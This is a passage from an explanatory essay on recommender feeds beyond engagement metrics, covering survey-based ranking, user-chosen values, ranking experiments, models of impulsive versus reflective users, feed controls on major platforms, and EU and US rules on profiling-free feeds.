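Facebook's Reels, a feed of short videos, now works partly in this way. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey question is "How well does this video match your interests?", answered on a five-point scale. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta says the change brings up more niche, high-quality videos and increases satisfaction, engagement and the share of people who return. Social Media Today reports that, by Meta's figures, the match with users' true interests rose from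 48.3 per cent before the surveys to more than 70 per cent afterwards. It is unclear whether these figures describe the videos people saw or how well the software identified their interests.

The choice of survey question matters as much as the method. If Ruth's feed has made her fonder of animals, she might give every dog clip five out of five for matching her interests, and using those ratings would narrow her feed further. She might answer differently if asked the next day whether she was glad she had watched a clip. Asking whether she had discovered anything that month would come closer to measuring her horizon, but her answer would describe the whole feed, and the platform would have to work out which videos had led to it.

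Platforms do ask such broader questions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a YouTube survey about the day's homepage, with answer options that include complaints such as "Too many 'clickbait' videos". It also addresses the fear that ranking by survey answers will drive users away. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers about individual items was associated with better long-term retention. Other models were not, depending on the question's wording and on how the platform defined retention. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no clear public evidence on how such ranking affects retention.

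Ranking by quality ratings replaces the user's judgement with an expert's, for example by favouring news from sources that professional reviewers consider reliable. This can help limit misinformation, which users may enjoy and even rate highly. But a news outlet's rating can't be used to judge whether Ruth should be watching news or practising the cello.

### Deciding which values count

Any aim beyond engagement requires someone to say what a good feed is. Stray and colleagues argue in their synthesis that a list of harms to avoid is not enough. A news recommender shouldn't promote falsehoods, but that rule doesn't determine which of a thousand true stories it should show.

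The researchers compiled a list of values from earlier collections, including a large BBC study of its users and surveys of AI ethics documents, and added others such as the feminist ethic of care. About forty members of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities, rated the values and discussed them in a workshop. The final list gives example measures for each value and design changes that could promote it, which makes the list more useful to an engineer than a statement of principles.

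The list doesn't settle conflicts between values. Free expression can make others feel unsafe. Inferring that someone has a disease could help them but would invade their privacy. In the hardest of their examples, a user whom the system has good reason to think has an eating disorder asks for dieting videos that research suggests would harm them. Respect for the user's control is a reason to show the videos, but concern for their well-being is a reason to refuse.

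Forty specialists are also a narrow group to choose values for billions of people. Stray and colleagues do not claim that the list is universal, and they describe how to define values and resolve trade-offs fairly as an open problem. They also point out that in many businesses, optimising content does not translate directly into revenue. A subscription service, for instance, needs people to renew, and current recommenders are poor at planning for that.

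### Values the user selects

Another answer is to let each user choose the values. In *Alexandria* (2025), Kolluri, Su and colleagues present a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed by any of 78 values. They began with 145 values from six existing lists, including the one by Stray and colleagues, then dropped those that a reader could not identify in a single post and merged those that often occurred together.

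A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value the user has selected, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The user gives the value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

score = Σ (rating × weight)

where Σ adds up the selected values. Suppose Ruth gives "Wisdom" a weight of 0.8 and "Cheerful" 0.5. A cellist's essay about practising, rated 2 for wisdom and 0 for cheerfulness, scores 1.6. A dog clip rated 0 and 2 scores 1.0, so the essay comes first. The chance that she will share either post doesn't enter the formula.

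In the larger of two studies, 257 people re-ranked their own feeds for ten minutes, using either the whole library of values or just one of the six lists. Their shared preferences were mostly for more posts that were cheerful, useful or wise and fewer from spammers. But 61.5 per cent of the library's values were each used by fewer than half of the people who had the full library, which supports offering a long list. In interviews with 12 other people, 10 preferred the full library to a single list. One participant decided "that's not for me" after seeing "obedient" on the list and thinking of videos about traditional wives.

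These studies show that people can use such a tool and like having a choice, but not that anyone was happier with the resulting feed after a month, or that the feed changed what they cared about. The extension also only reorders about 70 posts that X's own algorithm has already picked, so no choice of weights can bring back posts that the algorithm left out.

The formula also scores posts one at a time, so it cannot favour breadth. Kolluri and colleagues had to exclude "Diversity of Content" because no single post can be diverse. If Ruth selects "Wisdom", she may get ten wise posts on the same topic.

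People see different values in the same post, so the ratings are open to dispute. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues found that an ordinary language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with one another. Kolluri and colleagues report better results, with the model closer to the average human rating than individual raters were, but an average hides disagreement. If Ruth sees humility in a post where most people see none, a model that matches the average will be wrong for her. Epstein and colleagues therefore had each person label a few carefully chosen posts and adjusted the predictions to fit. The adjusted predictions matched a person's own judgements considerably better than other people's ratings did.

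Letting users make the choice answers the charge of paternalism, but their choices can become outdated. Ruth's selections reflect what she valued when she made them. If her values change and she doesn't update her selections, the feed will keep following the old ones.

### Five rankings tested for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports the longest test so far of alternative aims for ranking. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with a final sample of 9,386 Americans. A control group kept each platform's usual ranking, and each of the other participants got one of five alternatives.

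| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives held unexpected views |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on public affairs with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable |
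| Add News | Inserted news on topics of interest to the user from 95 credible outlets of varied politics |

With all five groups combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own. Only Add News and the ranking that also moved toxic posts down had clear effects individually.

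The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one result as strong as the one for polarisation. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect on X.

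The alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These results are evidence against the assumption that changing a platform's own ranking always reduces the time people spend there. Time spent isn't a measure of revenue, though, and the browser extension worked only on computers, so it couldn't detect changes in phone use.

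Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, possibly in place of posts they valued. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, and Add News did not improve knowledge of the news. If a platform adopted Add News, someone would have to decide whether a small reduction in users' hostility justified making them slightly less pleased with their feeds.

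That decision is harder to defend when a ranking is meant to change attitudes. The participants had agreed to take part in research, but ordinary users would have the new ranking imposed on them. The researchers reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. Existing rankings may also affect attitudes without users' agreement, so keeping them doesn't avoid the problem.

### Commonality

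All these rankings consider each user separately. The commonality metric that Ferraro and colleagues propose measures what a population shares. Suppose a service makes 1,000 film recommendations to 100 people, and 100 of those recommendations are for African films. It could give ten each to ten people who already love African cinema, or one to everybody. Collective diversity is the same in both cases, since the same films get the same number of recommendations. Commonality is much higher in the second, because everyone gains some familiarity with African film.

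Standard personalisation would usually leave people with less culture in common and bring works from neglected groups only to those already looking for them. Measures of individual satisfaction do not capture this harm.

Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on existing data about films, music and books. It captured something that measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not, and it remained reliable when some labels or users were missing. They conclude that raising it may require recommendations that are not personalised at all. Nobody in these tests watched or read anything as a result, so how much satisfaction users would lose is unknown. One recommendation also may not familiarise a person with anything, since Ruth could scroll past the film and learn at most its title.

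The metric gives considerable power to the editors who pick the categories. Ferraro and colleagues take public broadcasters as their model, though they admit that a broadcaster's independence from the state can be fragile. A commercial platform has no comparable institution and would have to create one before users had much reason to trust its choices.

### Thick models of value

A ranking can aim at the right value without reflecting what the user means by it. Ruth might select "True friendship" in Alexandria and get a stream of touching posts about other people's friends. She wanted to keep up with her own friends, because they have known her since school and she can be honest with them.

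Edelman and colleagues blame such failures on how systems represent values. A preference ordering records that someone chose A over B, but not why. A value written as text, as in Alexandria, has a name and a definition, but text has no agreed structure for separating a value from a slogan or for working out what the value requires in a new situation.

They propose "thick models of value", a family of structured representations that would include a value's connections to other values, shared norms and the reasons people give for it. They compare the structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. In one of their examples, an assistant asked about health works out that the user cares about "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible.

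Such a model might record that Ruth cares about the orchestra because she loves making something with other people. With that information, a system could suggest a local choir if she injured her hand, whereas a system that used only her history of watching cello videos would offer more of them. The model is also meant to distinguish a change she would endorse after thinking about it from one caused by pressure or drift. That would improve on the safe shifts that Carroll and colleagues use as a baseline, because a random feed can't supply reasons for a change.

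Edelman and colleagues also think that better models of individuals won't be enough. In their account, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, then a count of daily users at the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market. Each step loses information about what the user wanted. Even if the recommender modeled what Ruth wanted perfectly, the company would be under pressure to ignore it if its managers saw only user counts and revenue.

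The paper acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and it reports no trial in a recommender. Its claim to leave people free to choose their own values is also open to question, because the grammar has to exclude addictions and passing fads, and people disagree about which those are. Ruth's niece might say that following a particular singer is part of who she is, while her parents call it a fad. A system would need a way to decide between them, or to ask the niece for her reasons and accept an unexpected answer.

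## Giving users control over their recommendations

If a platform cannot tell what Ruth values, it could let her control her feed directly. Many people already try to control theirs by scrolling quickly past what they want less of and liking what they want more of. This fails when people's behaviour doesn't match their wishes, and it takes effort and foresight even when it works.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

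Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may want the host to move the bowl. Refilling every empty bowl serves guests well when it holds salad but badly when it holds crisps.

Their model divides a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave. But the impulsive self responds to whatever is on the screen, and after each item it keeps the user there with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If v is the average value of an item to the reflective self and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, then

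items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers later items, which have no value to the reflective self and each reduce the net value by W. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Ruth's feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
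|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of nine items, but one is worth nine times as much to Ruth as the other. The company cannot tell from session length alone which feed it has built. If engineers can change only the moreishness, they will get the longest visits when p is about 0.83. Ruth then watches ten items and gains nothing overall. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement in this way always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If moreishness increases any further, Ruth quits, although the company's engagement figures had only gone up until then.

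The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. A well-meant browser extension that re-ranked posts by past activity would have the same problem. Content that leaves users wanting more isn't always worse. If gripping videos are also more enjoyable on reflection, longer visits can be a good sign, up to a point.

In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the real ones and are assumed to stay fixed. The model therefore helps explain why Ruth watches more animal clips than she wants to, but not how she might come to want them.

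### The cost of retraining a feed

Ruth could skip dog clips she would enjoy, to teach the system that she prefers cello lessons. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worthwhile. Shirali models a user whose reflective self decides whether to start watching and whose impulsive self determines how long they stay, while the system tries to maximise viewing time.

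Suppose Ruth values a lesson at 10 and watches for 8 minutes, while she values a dog clip at 8 but it leads to 20 minutes of viewing. The system shows her dog clips because they keep her watching longer. If she refuses one, she gives up 8 now, but her refusal identifies her as a user who prefers lessons, because users who prefer dog clips never refuse them. The system then shows her lessons.

Whether she makes this sacrifice depends on how much she cares about later recommendations. If each one matters to her only γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, she effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) recommendations ahead. Shirali shows that she will refuse the dog only if

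1/(1 − γ) > b/(b − a)

where b is the value of the better item and a the value of the more tempting one. Here she must look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the dog clip were worth 5 to her, the figure would be 2, and if it were worth 9, it would be 10. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. If Ruth looks less far ahead than this, she keeps watching dogs and the system keeps showing them. The threshold applies when users like her are too few to change what the system shows by default.

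A button that signals disinterest makes this easier. Suppose pressing it takes Ruth 0.2 units of effort. She can press it and still watch some dog clips. As long as she watches fewer than 40 per cent of them, dog clips produce less viewing time than lessons would, so the system has no incentive to keep showing them. With the button, Ruth needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5.

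Real feeds are probably harder to steer. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, so a single refusal can identify Ruth. An actual recommender might need dozens of refusals. The button also helps only if the platform acts on it.

### Controls on the main platforms

Facebook has had such buttons since 2022, when Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* introduced them as "Show more" and "Show less". Meta later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate* quotes Meta's explanation that the buttons "temporarily" change the ranking scores of a post and others like it. In the invented ranking that put a dog clip ahead of a cello lesson by 2.29 points to 1.63, a 30 per cent cut would lower the clip's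 score to 1.60 and put the lesson first. When the cut expired, the clip would return to the top unless Ruth's behaviour had changed.

Newer controls let people edit the interests that the software has inferred. Instagram launched one called "Your Algorithm" for its Reels videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026). Facebook followed in October 2026 with a version that includes a chatbot prompt, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Users see an automatically generated list of their interests, can add or remove topics, and can describe what they want in their own words. Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked in a post, which could help when a click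 or a pause is ambiguous.

Trattner (2026), a researcher who studies news recommenders, reports in the essay *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but also that it combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Hutchinson (2026) adds in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. That could be a problem for someone trying to acquire a taste. If Ruth adds Bartók and skips the first few pieces, the extra weight may run out before she has heard enough to enjoy him.

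TikTok offers keyword filters and topic controls, though it says the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, after which the system starts learning again from what they do. People can reset without unfollowing any accounts, which protects connections they value but also leaves in place accounts they followed because of earlier recommendations. On X, follows of this kind may have helped the algorithm's effects persist after people switched it off.

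### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner imagines someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads everything about the disease and watches videos about treatments. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed keeps recommending content about the illness. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should outweigh a deliberate request made today.

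One answer is that people change their minds and forget about their settings. If Ruth removed dogs from her interests in March and got a puppy in June, she might welcome videos on training it. But watching a clip is weak evidence that she has changed her mind, since she may have watched it on impulse. A single response can also have lasting effects, as it did when a Chinese platform's bedtime reminders ended up increasing late-night use. If the system treats an instruction as one signal among hundreds, a few impulsive views could override a choice the user made deliberately.

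Trattner proposes that platforms distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while "show less" could adapt to later behaviour. Users should also be able to see fewer disaster videos they didn't ask for without losing a local newspaper they follow, and the platform should tell them what it will show instead. This seems right, and it also works in the case of the puppy. If Ruth started searching for dog training, the system could ask whether she wanted to lift the exclusion instead of deciding for her.

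Researchers could test whether existing controls work as described by checking whether an excluded topic returns early, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because topics go in and out of fashion. If the number of dog clips Ruth saw fell by half after she pressed the button, but also fell by half for similar users who had not pressed it, the button probably did nothing. Trattner notes that a successful test would not show that controls improve mental health or reduce polarisation.

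### Writing a feed in plain language

On the social network Bluesky, users can subscribe to feeds that other people have built. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) made a tool that builds such feeds from a user's written description, without using their clicks. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and preferences, which the user can edit. The software collects posts from those sources, and the model scores each from 0 to 10 by how well it fits the preferences. Posts the user never wants to see score 0 and are removed. The user then chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

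Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and gave interviews before and after. They built 36 feeds; 20 combined several topics and 15 included instructions to filter something out. Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70 per cent of the posts relevant, 16 per cent irrelevant and 7 per cent to be posts that the system should have excluded.

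Several participants discovered things they had not found elsewhere, such as articles from newspapers they didn't follow. One was glad they could like or reply to a post without worrying about the effect on future recommendations. Others followed some accounts out of politeness or professional duty, and were relieved that those follows no longer determined what they saw.

The participants disagreed about how well existing controls work. One said that asking Twitter for less of something had made no difference. Another had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but said that "not interested" worked well on Twitter. People often misjudge what their feeds are doing, so these impressions cannot replace a test of the controls.

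The main drawback of Bonsai was the effort it required. Four participants worked on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes because the first version was good enough. The first feed disappointed the other six, who either stopped using it or built a new one. Some people also struggled to describe what they wanted, such as posts that suited their sense of humour. One said that every feed creates an echo chamber, but that it felt bad to write the rules for one explicitly.

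All but one of the participants were academics, all were regular Bluesky users, and the study had no control group. It shows that motivated people can build feeds they like, but not that most people would, or that anyone's interests changed. Brown quotes Stray and colleagues' observation that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with" platforms' controls, but adds that this concerns simple buttons and may not apply to more ambitious tools. These include recommenders that users talk to and "middleware", independent services that would rank a platform's posts by their own rules. There seems to be little public evidence on how many people use the newest controls. People who never open the settings will still get the platform's default.

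### How people want their preferences to change

Most controls let Ruth say what she wants to see, but she may also have wishes about what she will enjoy in future. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference, which is close to Frankfurt's second-order desire. They distinguish four combinations, illustrated here with examples from Ruth's life.

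| | Ruth enjoys it | Ruth doesn't enjoy it |
|---|---|---|
| Glad of her reaction | Cello lessons | Celebrity gossip |
| Wishes she reacted differently | Dog clips | Bartók's quartets |

A user's clicks might reveal what attracts her, but not which interests she wants to develop. If she clicks on dogs but wants to learn to enjoy Bartók, a system that relied only on her clicks would show her dogs and never Bartók.

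Ashton and Franklin distinguish how people feel about their current tastes from what tastes they want in the future, since people don't always want to lose a guilty pleasure. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole kind of cooking. People also care about how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to learn to love Bartók by listening repeatedly, but object if the same change came from a sequence of videos that a company chose to make that person easier to predict.

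Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should get a user's consent before showing something it predicts will change their preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. If it inferred from a few evenings of viewing that someone loved 1970s musicals, the person could say that this was a passing exception.

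This is a better standard than the random feed Carroll and colleagues used to judge whether a shift in preferences was safe, because it involves asking the person concerned. But asking about every video would be too burdensome, and predicting how a video will change a viewer's tastes is much harder than describing its contents, as film classifiers do. A platform could more realistically ask every few months about a direction of change, such as whether Ruth would like to develop a taste for twentieth-century music.

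Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences and then follow them. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. They leave open how easily a recommender could shift such a wish over several years. A platform could keep Ruth's earlier answers and show them to her when her new ones differ, so that she would at least know she had changed.

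### Explaining recommendations

People can correct what a system has inferred about them only if they know what it has inferred. Brown compares recommendations to advice from a partner about a new job. "You should take it" is less useful than "You should take it, because you would be a great manager" or "because it would halve your commute". Someone who hears the reason can decide whether it matters to them.

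The usual explanation, that "users like you" engaged with similar posts, does not meet this standard because it leaves out how the users are alike. They might share Ruth's viewing habits, her age or her postcode. Brown thinks a useful explanation must include which similarities the system used and how much weight each had. With that information, Farah, in Brown's example, would have known that her feed reflected her address and not her behaviour.

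Engineers can explain recommendations either by adding a separate explanation after a complex model has made its choice or by using a model whose workings people can follow. The first approach is easier to add to existing systems but gives less insight into how they work. Both are difficult because recommenders group people by patterns that may not match any familiar category. In 2018 some black Netflix users thought the service was targeting them by race, because the films it suggested to them often featured black characters. Brown describes this as an unintended effect of software designed to find any pattern that predicted engagement. An accurate explanation of such a pattern might be too complicated to be useful.

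### Asking for the unfamiliar

Controls could also narrow a person's horizon further. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, the journalist whose recommendations led her to realise that she was bisexual. If Spotify had always asked her first what she wanted to hear, she would probably not have asked for a "sapphic" playlist. Ruth cannot request Georgian choral singing if she has never heard of it, and a list of interests that software has inferred from her behaviour is unlikely to include it either.

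Ruth can still ask in general terms for something unfamiliar. Some Bonsai users did this successfully, and one said the point of the feed was to see things they would not otherwise encounter. But another user asked for new accounts and found the result slightly overwhelming because everything came from strangers. That user was happier with a feed about print media and zines. A request for novelty may work better if the system connects new subjects to something the person already knows. For Ruth, the system might start with a piece for choir and cello.

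Brown suggests that platforms can use controls to propose new interests to users as well as to record what users say they want. A platform could tell people that they often engage with posts popular in a certain community and ask whether they want more. This would help more with interests that someone's behaviour already hints at, as House's did, than with interests that haven't affected their behaviour.

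Someone whose wishes have narrowed along with their horizons is harder to help. If Ruth is content with animal clips, she has no reason to open the settings, and no control will help her until she wants something else. The default feed would have to introduce new subjects before she asks for them. Letting her refuse them would make this less paternalistic than deciding what she should watch.

### Legal rights over feeds

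The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some rights over recommendations. Trattner explains that Article 27 requires the platforms it covers to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and the ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose between them directly. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large must offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Neither article gives users a general right to reset their recommendations.

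A right to choose a feed gives users little control if the app keeps resetting their choice. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram select a feed without profiling, and to keep that setting when they closed and reopened the app.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further than the two articles by recommending complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their duties to children. Trattner would like to extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection proposal that the Commission was still preparing in November 2026.

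In the United States, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, generally require a parent's consent before a platform can show a minor a feed selected using the minor's data. Unlike a right to choose, these laws change the default, so they can protect children who would never open the settings.

A feed without profiling is not necessarily better. It might show everyone the most popular items, or it might list posts from followed accounts in chronological order. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. For Ruth's niece, a feed of popular items might be full of dogs, and one that showed only the accounts she already follows would be unlikely to introduce her to a choir.
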